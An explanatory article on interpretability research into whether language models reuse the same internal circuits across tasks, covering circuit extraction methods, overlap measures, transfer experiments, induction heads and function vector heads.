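# Shared internal circuits reused across tasks as a mechanism of transfer

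## Circuits, transfer and how the two might be linked

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. One network can translate, add numbers, write code and answer questions about history using a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Interpretability researchers, who study what computations those weights carry out, have found parts of such networks that are active in many different tasks. Training a model on one task can also improve or worsen its performance on another. A natural hypothesis linking these observations is that skills carry over because tasks share parts of the network.

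It is an open question whether a model uses the same circuits in different domains. If the same circuits perform most of the computation in mathematics, law and biology, improvements in mathematics should carry over to the other two with little extra effort, but if each domain has its own circuits, each needs its own training. The strongest version of the sharing hypothesis posits a general reasoning core, a single set of circuits that does the reasoning in every domain.

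### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this design in terms that later circuit research took over. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. That vector is the beginning of the token's residual stream. A series of layers then adds to the stream. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Every head and every MLP takes its input from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so that the stream at the end is simply a sum:

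$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} h(x) + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m(x)$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's initial vector. A last matrix turns $x_{\text{final}}$ into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a communication channel because it does no processing itself. Components add their outputs to the stream, so whatever a head writes in layer 3 stays there until something cancels it. A component in layer 4 or layer 40 can read that result, and any number of later steps can use it without recomputing it. Space in the stream is scarce, though, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

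An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. At position $i$ it computes

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to that position. The head works out the $A_{ij}$ afresh for every text, by comparing the vectors it finds there. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ stay the same once training is over. So the place a head draws from varies with the prompt, while the way it transforms what it finds does not. That is roughly what a reusable part ought to look like: the same head could copy a person's name in one text and a color in another.

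An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, puts each of the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to write the result back to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP neurons, which are harder to interpret than attention heads. Elhage and colleagues studied models of at most two layers and left MLPs out of most of their analysis, partly because they had much less success understanding MLPs.

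Researchers describe circuits at different levels of detail. The coarse unit is a component, meaning a whole attention head or a whole MLP block, and the fine unit is a single neuron. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares five models, which each have between 234 and 1,188 components but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. The level of detail matters a great deal because two tasks can easily use the same component but different neurons inside it.

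Another unit is the feature, a direction in a model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) that represents one recognizable property, such as being in French or being the name of a city. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Li and Subramani point out that two tasks relying on different features in the same head or MLP block will share that component.

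A circuit is a small set of connected units that is causally responsible for a behavior. If you draw the model as a graph, with units as nodes and an edge wherever one unit's output feeds another, the circuit is the sparse part of the graph that produces the behavior. Researchers test for causal responsibility by ablation. They disable a unit by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, and see whether the behavior breaks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, define a circuit more loosely as the path through a model's components that computes some behavior. One of their examples is a sentence in which Matthew and Robert are at school and Robert gives a ring to somebody. Some attention heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and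 others copy the remaining name, "Matthew", to the end.

### Transfer and format generalization

Transfer is improvement on one task caused by training on another. Researchers measure it by testing a model on task B, training it only on task A, and then testing it on B again. The training is often fine-tuning, the further training of an already capable model on a narrower set of examples. The score on B can also fall, which is usually called negative transfer.

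Format generalization differs from transfer, though the two are often discussed together. A model that can answer "17 + 25" may also answer "seventeen plus twenty-five", or a story about apples with the same numbers, without any training in between. The model already has the mechanisms it needs, and the only issue is whether the new wording activates them. Success is therefore some evidence of how widely an existing circuit applies, but not of how further training would affect that circuit or any other task.

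Nor does format generalization require one identical circuit for every wording. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task that differ in syntax, subject domain or complexity. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common, the average overlap between their most important edges lies between 0.30 and 0.66. In one case, a task of keeping track of which entity goes with which property, the circuit for one variant reproduced 93% of the model's behavior on that variant. A circuit taken from a different variant managed 39%. (The same work uses "transfer" for this kind of test, where a circuit found on one variant has to account for another. Nothing is learned in the process, so it is not transfer in the sense used here.)

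### From a shared unit to a better score

The proposed causal link between sharing and transfer is that when tasks A and B both use some unit U, training on A makes U work better, which improves performance on B.

Each of these steps can fail. U may appear in both circuits but do unrelated work in each. Training may raise the score on A by changing parts that only A uses, leaving U unchanged. It may also change U in a way that helps A but harms B, and there is some evidence of this. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on one task and tested them on a dissimilar one, for instance sentiment classification and translation. Scores on the untrained task generally fell, and they fell further when the two tasks' components overlapped more. Even if U improves for both tasks,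 something else may limit performance on B.

It follows that evidence can bear on three separate claims, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

*Overlap* is the weakest. It holds when the circuits for A and B contain some of the same units. A researcher can establish it by extracting both circuits and counting the units they share, but the count doesn't show what those units do. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components common to the circuits of six tasks, which ranged from addition to science questions. Fourteen were whole MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which sent 7.9 times more attention to the marker at the beginning of the text than to the prompt itself. Components like these may do general processing that every task needs, without making addition and science questions alike in any interesting way.

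*Causal reuse* is a stricter criterion, which requires that the shared unit do the same job in both tasks and that disabling it impair both. Testing for it involves examining what the unit reads and writes in each task as well as ablating it, because ablation alone can't show that the unit does the same job in both. Cutting the power to a building, for example, stops both the lifts and the lights, even though they work by different mechanisms.

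*Transfer through reuse* is the claim that people usually care about. Testing it requires a training experiment that shows that B improves after training on A and that the improvement comes from the change in U. Training on A might instead just accustom the model to giving short answers in the form that the grader of B accepts. A direct check would be to repeat the training with U frozen. If the gain on B disappears while the gain on A largely remains, the change in U probably caused the gain on B. Li and colleagues ran a similar check on losses. When they froze the components that two tasks shared and trained the rest, the model recovered part of its lost performance on the second task. That supports a causal role for the shared components in interference, but something else must explain the rest of the loss.

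### A toy example

The following numbers are invented, purely for illustration. Suppose that each of two tasks takes two stages. The first stage is common to both, say finding the relevant facts in a passage. The other belongs to one task alone. A task succeeds only if both of its stages do, and the stages succeed or fail independently, so the success rate is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = s \times b$$

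with $s$ for the shared stage and $b$ for the task's own. Training on the first task lifts $s$ from 0.6 to 0.9 and changes nothing else. What happens to the second task depends on $b$:

| Second task's own stage | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds at 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| succeeds at 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The shared stage is the same in both rows and improves by the same amount, and the second task's score rises by half in each. But the absolute gain is $b$ times the change in $s$, so it is very small when $b$ is 0.1. A researcher who tested the model on 100 questions before training and another 100 after would easily notice a jump from 48% to 72%. A move from 6% to 9% is smaller than the sampling error of such a comparison, which is nearly 4 points, so the researcher would probably report no transfer. That would be a fair description of the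 scores, but it would be wrong to conclude that the tasks don't share a working part.

The example also assumes that improving the shared stage helps every task. If training instead fits the stage to the first task's passages, the stage could get worse on the second task's passages, dropping from 0.6 to 0.5. With $b$ at 0.8, the second task would then fall from 0.48 to 0.40. Transfer would be negative even though the overlap is complete and the reuse is causal.

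Real circuits are messier, but tasks do get stuck at one step. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium, a small, older model from OpenAI, lists of three colored objects and asked for the color of one of them. The model always named a color from the list, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The heads that copied the answer were largely the same ones that do so in the Matthew-and-Robert task. The heads that suppress wrong candidates in that task were also active, but they suppressed right and wrong colors alike. When the researchers forced three of these heads, plus another that suppresses whatever it attends to, to attend to the wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This manual repair required knowing the right answer in advance, so it isn't an example of transfer. But it shows that a model can have most of a circuit in place and still fail a task about half the time because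 one stage lacks a good signal.

### Neural reuse in the brain

The idea that one part can serve many tasks appeared earlier in brain science, and Merullo and colleagues borrow its name from there. The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argued in *Neural reuse* (2010) that brain circuits established for one purpose commonly acquire others, often without losing the original one. He distinguished a circuit's "working", the low-level operation it performs, from its "uses", the many activities that draw on that operation. In a review of 1,469 brain-imaging experiments from eleven domains, including vision, language, emotion and reasoning, he found that a typical region of the cortex was active in nine of them.

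Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2012), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, looked at which regions tend to be active together during tasks in ten domains. On average, two domains shared more regions than random networks of the same size would (0.60 against 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1), but fewer connections between regions (0.09 against 0.14). The brain seems to reuse the same regions in different combinations. A list of shared parts would miss this, in a transformer as well as in a cortex.

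Imaging of this kind shows activity, so it is closer to evidence of overlap than of causal reuse. Anderson and Penner-Wilger also cite evidence closer to an ablation, in which stimulating certain regions disrupts people's awareness of their own fingers as well as their handling of numbers.

Anderson expected maps of shared circuits to predict which tasks interfere with each other. He also thought that exercising one ability might strengthen another, and cited a finding that handling objects can improve schoolchildren's reading comprehension. Some of the interference he had in mind occurs when a person operating a complicated machine needs one circuit for two things at the same time. A transformer answering two separate prompts has no such conflict, because both prompts use the same weights and neither changes them. Its tasks conflict during training, when an update for one task changes weights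 that another task also depends on.

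## How shared circuits are found and what overlap shows

To compare two tasks' circuits, researchers must first extract both. Most extraction methods derive from activation patching, which needs two prompts per example. The clean prompt elicits the behavior, and the corrupted prompt differs from it as little as possible but has a different correct answer. For addition, Li and Subramani pair "Compute: 47 + 63 =" with the same prompt using different numbers. For multiple-choice science questions, they reorder the answer options, which changes the correct letter without changing the question.

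### From patching to gradients

The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. A third run uses the clean prompt again, but this time the researcher overwrites one unit's activation with its value from the corrupted run and lets the later layers respond. The unit's effect is the resulting change in the score of the right answer:

$$e_c = L\big(x;\ a_c \leftarrow a_c(x')\big) - L(x)$$

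Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one, $a_c$ the activation of unit $c$, and $L$ the score, such as the log-probability of the right answer. A strongly negative $e_c$ means that the score depended on the clean value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this procedure, called noising, from denoising. Noising tests whether a unit is necessary. Denoising inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the unit is sufficient to restore the answer.

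Exact patching takes one run per unit per example. Patching every MLP neuron of Qwen3-4B, the largest model that Li and Subramani studied, on 1,000 examples would take about 350 million runs. Attribution patching avoids this by assuming that the score responds to each activation along a straight line. The estimated effect is then the change in the activation times the slope:

$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

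Two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes the slopes, score every unit at once.

A unit that has the same activation on both prompts scores zero, even if the model can't do the task without it, so the circuit contains only units whose activations differ between the prompts. When two science questions differ only in the order of their options, the method should favor units that track which letter goes with the answer over units that store scientific facts, and the resulting "science questions" circuit may contain few units specific to science.

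The straight-line assumption fails when a unit's effect saturates. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the score rises one for one with an activation up to 1 and is flat beyond that, and that the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Real patching would lower the score by 1. The slope at 3 is zero, though, so attribution patching gives the unit no credit at all. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) deals with this by averaging the slope at several points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one:

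$$\hat e_c^{\,\mathrm{IG}} = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top} \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

The vectors $z$ and $z'$ are the initial token vectors of the two prompts. Li and Subramani use $m = 5$. If the activation in the example changes linearly as the input moves between those vectors, it takes the values 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The slopes there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. The estimated effect is therefore $-3 \times 0.4 = -1.2$, much closer to the true effect of $-1$ than the earlier estimate of zero.

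### How much overlap to expect by chance

Once each task has a circuit, the usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to misread as the fraction of each circuit's units that are shared. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their units, because the union in the denominator counts the unshared units of both.

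Some overlap will occur by luck. If a model has $N$ units and each circuit is a random fraction $p$ of them, the circuits should share about $p^2N$ units, and their union should contain $2pN - p^2N$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p}{2-p}$$

The index expected by chance is about 0.053 for circuits containing 10% of the units and about 0.005 for circuits containing 1%. An index of 0.05 would therefore be close to the chance level for 10% circuits but ten times the chance level for 1% circuits.

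The formula assumes that every unit is equally likely to end up in a circuit. Real methods select some units much more often than others, and accounting for this can make the overlap expected by chance far higher.

### Components overlap, neurons mostly don't

Li and Subramani ran the broadest comparison of this kind. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (the Matthew-and-Robert task), multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of science exam questions. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of units as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They ran this procedure separately on whole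 components and on single neurons, and repeated it with relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the same activation difference by a modified slope.

To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and compared the damage across tasks. Write $\Delta_A^B$ for the drop in accuracy on task A when they ablate task B's circuit. The specificity gap for A is the drop from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other five:

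$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

| Units | Scoring method | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | Specificity gap, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Component circuits are stable across the examples of a task, but under EAP-IG, knocking out the addition circuit hurts science questions about as much as knocking out the science circuit does. Component circuits for different tasks overlap at 0.56 on average. Knocking out a neuron circuit hurts its own task much more than others, and neuron circuits have close to zero overlap for nearly every pair of tasks except the two halves of ARC. However, few neurons recur across the examples of a task. The pattern held when activations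 were replaced with averages instead of zeros. Under EAP-IG, the gap between the damage to a circuit's own task and the damage to other tasks was then 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

Much of the 0.56 overlap, which compares with a chance level of 0.053, arises because EAP-IG favors MLP blocks. Only 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components are MLP blocks, yet they make up about 22 of the 23 or 24 components in a typical task circuit. Two random picks of 22 blocks out of 26 would overlap at 0.73, only slightly below the roughly 0.77 overlap among the MLP blocks in the model's circuits. Llama-3.2-3B gives better evidence of sharing. There, an average example's circuit contains between 17 and all 28 of the MLP blocks, depending on the task. If the tasks drew that many blocks at random, about four would appear in all six circuits, compared with the actual 14.

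Those are the 14 blocks among the 17 common components described earlier. When Li and Subramani split pairs of circuits into common and exclusive parts, ablating the common part caused the largest drop in performance on every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive parts mostly hurt other tasks about as much as their own. Addition was again the exception, as ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

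Neurons can also be the wrong level of detail. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged. A follow-up with features in Gemma 2 2B may explain why. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples also left accuracy unchanged, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary with the example. If so, a circuit averaged over many examples leaves out the features that solve the task.

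The scoring method also affects which components end up in a circuit. On the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP overlap at only 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks. Comparisons of circuits from different papers therefore need to account for the scoring method each paper used.

### Variants of the same task

If circuits for unrelated tasks can overlap so much, you might expect circuits for two versions of one task to be nearly interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests this on 136 pairs of variants in three models, using the faithfulness score

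$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over the alternative, $G$ is the full model, $C$ the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\varnothing$ the model with all of it ablated. A circuit that fully reproduces the behavior scores 1. In 43 of the 136 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

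Entity binding, the entity-tracking task mentioned earlier, supplies 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. All nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions. When transfer fails, the drop can be large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own variant but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

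Structural overlap barely predicted which pairs transferred. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

The same work shows that a highly faithful circuit can contain more than one mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit extracted from addition prompts scored −0.17 on entity binding, and an entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit extracted from an equal mix of the two kinds of prompt scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Only 28% of its edges were in both separate circuits, and most of the rest were in one or the other, so the method had apparently combined two mechanisms in one circuit.

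Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite case, circuits that look different but do the same work. They used a pure copying task in which the model sees a random word sequence A B C D, some distractors, and then A B C again, and has to produce D. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control mixture. They extracted a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

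In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits for the same frequency band and 0.366 between two circuits for different bands. That difference is statistically reliable but tiny, and the low overlap within a band shows how much extracted circuits vary even when the task stays the same. Edges that appeared in only one condition's circuits also helped in the other conditions. When added to the edges common to all conditions, they raised accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. Their explanation is that a model has several redundant routes to an answer, and small differences in the input affect which ones the extraction method keeps.

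A null result like this might just mean the tests were too weak. To rule that out, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task in which one cue called for copying from the prompt and another for a memorized answer. The same tests detected the difference. In a replication on subject-verb agreement, the circuits also differed in structure and transferred broadly.

The two studies are compatible, since changing which object a question asks about may well change the computation, while substituting rare words for common ones may not. But some of the failures among the 136 pairs could still come from variation between repeated extractions, because that study judged failures only against the noise from resampling test prompts. Comparing the studies also suggests that higher overlap doesn't always mean more similar computation, since copying circuits that overlap at 0.37 seem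 to do the same computation, while variants that overlap at 0.55 often have circuits that can't stand in for each other.

How a study evaluates a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even connections that the circuit-finding method rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this practice raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections.

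### Whether there is one circuit to find

Comparing the circuits for two tasks assumes that each task has only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) challenged this assumption in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They extracted a circuit for indirect object identification from GPT-2, then ran the search again with a penalty on every edge it had already selected. Both circuits solved the task perfectly with the rest of the model set to zero. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they shared 96, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, though it is about double the roughly 0.019 expected by chance for sets of these sizes. It is still very small for two complete solutions to the same task.

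Over 20 searches without the penalty, the edges common to all 20 circuits made up only 0.3% of the edges in any of them. This is weaker evidence against a common core than it seems, because with circuits of about 3% of the model's edges, practically no edge should appear in all 20 by chance, and 20 edges did. The researchers intersected the circuits they had found and got 11 edges that solved more than 90% of the examples on their own. Three of those edges solved 86.7%. When the researchers banned these three from the search, they could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, but they could find one for each of the two sentence templates separately. So the mixed task seems to have a common core, though not every sentence needs it.

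The same three edges show how redundancy can make ablation results misleading. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. But removing any two dropped accuracy to about 31%.

How much the circuits found for a task vary also depends on what they have to reproduce. One method extracted circuits from GPT-2 for a task that requires choosing between two names. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap between runs was 0.34. When they only had to choose the correct name, it was 0.064. More parts of GPT-2 can choose the correct name than can reproduce all of its next-token probabilities.

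In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a small study of models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, Yavuz (2026) found similar redundancy among neurons. For two-step questions, he looked for groups of 12 neurons that, when patched, would make the model give the intermediate step instead of the final answer, such as Simba instead of Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

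*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes from earlier work that two circuits can do the same job without overlapping. Low overlap between two tasks' circuits is therefore weak evidence that the tasks use different mechanisms, because the extraction may have returned different circuits from among many adequate ones.

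### From overlap to causal reuse

Cross-task ablation is the obvious first test of causal reuse. Disabling the shared unit should harm both tasks but leave some unrelated task mostly intact, because otherwise the unit may just be something the model needs for every prompt. The component circuits of Li and Subramani fail this second condition. Their failure also bears on earlier findings of reuse, such as the 78% of attention heads common to two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. Such overlap alone doesn't distinguish a common algorithm from components the model needs for every prompt.

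Any ablation removes capacity, so the damage has to exceed what ablating a comparable random set would cause. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M strings containing different numbers of two symbols and picked eight attention heads that influenced the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They then tested these heads on a task in plain English, where each of sixteen reports supports one of two states (an item is open or closed) and the model has to judge whether one state has more support than the other. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Since the researchers had chosen the heads without using any English reports, this is fairly strong evidence that both tasks depend on these heads.

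Such a match isn't always possible. If a circuit includes 22 of a model's 26 MLP blocks, only four are left outside it, too few for a control set with the same number and kind of components.

Even a properly matched set of random neurons can be an inadequate control, as Yavuz found with questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons in a small Qwen model cut its margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did nothing. The drop also occurred on rephrased and new questions, as reuse would predict. But replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions hardly changed the margin, because the activations were nearly the same whatever the question was. The model relied on this constant input, which showed no sign of carrying information about a particular city. Swapping in activations from another example of the same task takes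 little extra work and catches cases like this that random neurons miss.

None of these tests shows that the unit performs the same operation in both tasks. The eight heads in Pythia might count evidence in both tasks, or they might just help to choose between "yes" and "no", which both sets of prompts call for. Researchers can test this by transplanting activations. If a head writes the same kind of information in A and in B, inserting its output from a prompt of A into a prompt of B should have the predicted effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this across frequency bands and found the activations interchangeable. Li, Khargonekar and Shen took their replacement activations from other English prompts, so their result concerns which heads matter, not whether the heads carry the same content.

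Examining which tokens an attention head attends to can also help show what it does. In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads shared by all six tasks attend to the tokens relevant to the current task, except for one that mostly attends to the beginning-of-text marker. This is consistent with a general operation for retrieving relevant information. Li and Subramani left the 14 shared MLP blocks for future work, so what most of the shared components do is still unknown.

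## Induction heads and in-context learning

Induction heads are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in a text. They are strong candidates for a reusable component because researchers know what operation they perform as well as where they are active. Much of the interest in them comes from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up information or a task from its prompt without changing its weights. The same heads would have to work for whatever task the prompt contains, although in-context learning is not itself transfer.

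### How two heads continue a pattern

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A again. An induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each position to the one just before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The residual stream at B then contains the information that the previous token was A.

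The induction head uses this information to decide where to attend. Any attention head computes a query from the current position $i$ and a key from each earlier position $j$, and attends most where the two match. Leaving out a scaling constant,

$$A_{ij} \propto \exp\big((W_Q x_i)^{\top} (W_K x_j)\big)$$

In an induction head, the query reflects the current token, while the key at position $j$ reflects the token before $j$ rather than the token at $j$. The query at the second A therefore best matches the key at B, which follows the first A. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ then copy B's identity to the current position, raising B's logit.

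This works whatever A and B are, even if they never occurred together in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore define induction heads by their behavior on random tokens. The model sees a random sequence of $s$ tokens twice, and each head gets a prefix-matching score, its average attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first:

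$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

In the eight small models that *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) covers, the best head scores between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. To qualify as an induction head, a head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to.

The same behavior can come from a different mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues found signs that an earlier head copies the position of the first A to the second A, and that the induction head then attends to the position after the first A.

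### Names, code, translation and abstract patterns

Literal copying is enough to predict a lot of text, such as a character's name in a novel or a stock phrase like "public static void" in Java code. Olsson and colleagues also looked for less literal cases in a model with 13 billion parameters. One induction head attended from a German sentence to the words that came next in meaning in its English and French versions, even where the word order differed. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a color with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category.

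Both heads also met the random-token definition, although the translation head copied much more weakly than a literal copying head. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads apply the same match-and-copy rule to more abstract inputs. If earlier layers represent "largest" and "größte" with similar vectors, matching and copying those vectors amounts to translation. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a few hand-picked heads.

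In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more systematically by looking for heads that copy whole words. They used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head's output raises the probability of "ax" before the model has produced "w", the head is probably copying the whole word. The heads with the strongest effect of this kind had little overlap with the heads that copied single random tokens.

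In Llama-2-7B, ablating the word-copying heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left verbatim copying intact. Ablating the token-copying heads instead left the model able to translate but unable to copy nonsense. With 32 token-copying heads ablated, it paraphrased sentences it should have repeated, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension. The results for token-copying heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B. So two tasks can rely on the same kind of operation but mostly use different heads for it.

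### The 2022 claim

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Of the 34 models they studied, those with more than one layer improved abruptly early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The gap in loss grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, in which no head can build on another's output, developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

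"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested for a causal link by changing the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token's key, which removes the need for a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. In small models without MLPs, ablating induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

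They proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models too, but they had no ablations for their largest models. They also cautioned that in models with MLPs, some in-context learning could come from interactions between MLPs and heads, so the damage from ablating a head doesn't show how much the head contributes by itself. The abrupt change might also mark when a model learns to chain heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one result. The caution about MLPs was justified, since *Reading Without a Reader* finds that in Pythia-70M, removing the best induction head lowered a score for in-context copying by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

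### Function vector heads

Learning a task from examples is different from predicting the 500th token well. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model should answer "small", which it can't copy from the prompt. Two research groups independently found that models form a compact representation of such a task, called a function vector. The heads that produce it are called function vector heads.

Researchers find these heads by patching. They average a head's activation over many correct prompts for task $t$, giving $\bar a^{t}$. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrate the task, and insert the average. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

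$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt. Adding up the average outputs of the best heads gives the function vector itself. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts one from a single prompt instead, to study what each example contributes.

A function vector specifies a task, but the model needs other attention heads to carry it out. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) shows this with abstract patterns such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. With no examples in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Adding the function vector for ABA raised that to 86%, while random vectors of the same size didn't help. Ablating nine heads that retrieve the answer, with the vector still added, lowered accuracy to 13%.

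### Which heads matter for learning from examples

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They defined each group as the top 2% of heads by the relevant score. In seven models the groups had no heads in common, and in the other five, 5% to 15% of the induction heads were also function vector heads. The two scores were still correlated. In most models, function vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function vector scores. Ablating induction heads could therefore impair in-context learning by removing heads that also carry function vectors.

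To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt ablated the highest-scoring induction heads that were not among the top 2% of function vector heads, and the highest-scoring function vector heads that were not among the top 2% of induction heads. They ablated between 1% and 20% of heads, replacing each ablated head's output with its average, and gave the model ten examples per prompt. They scored the heads on 26 tasks and tested accuracy on 19 others.

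Ablating induction heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads did without the exclusion, but only about as much with the exclusion in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, ablating induction heads and ablating function vector heads had similar effects. On the 2022 measure, which is the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens, ablating induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters.

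This changed the 2022 account by separating two meanings of "in-context learning". Induction heads remain important for predicting later tokens, but few-shot accuracy (accuracy on a task shown through a few examples) depends mainly on function vector heads. The comparison somewhat favors function vector heads because researchers select them for their effect on few-shot answers, but select induction heads for where they attend in random text. Testing on separate tasks reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

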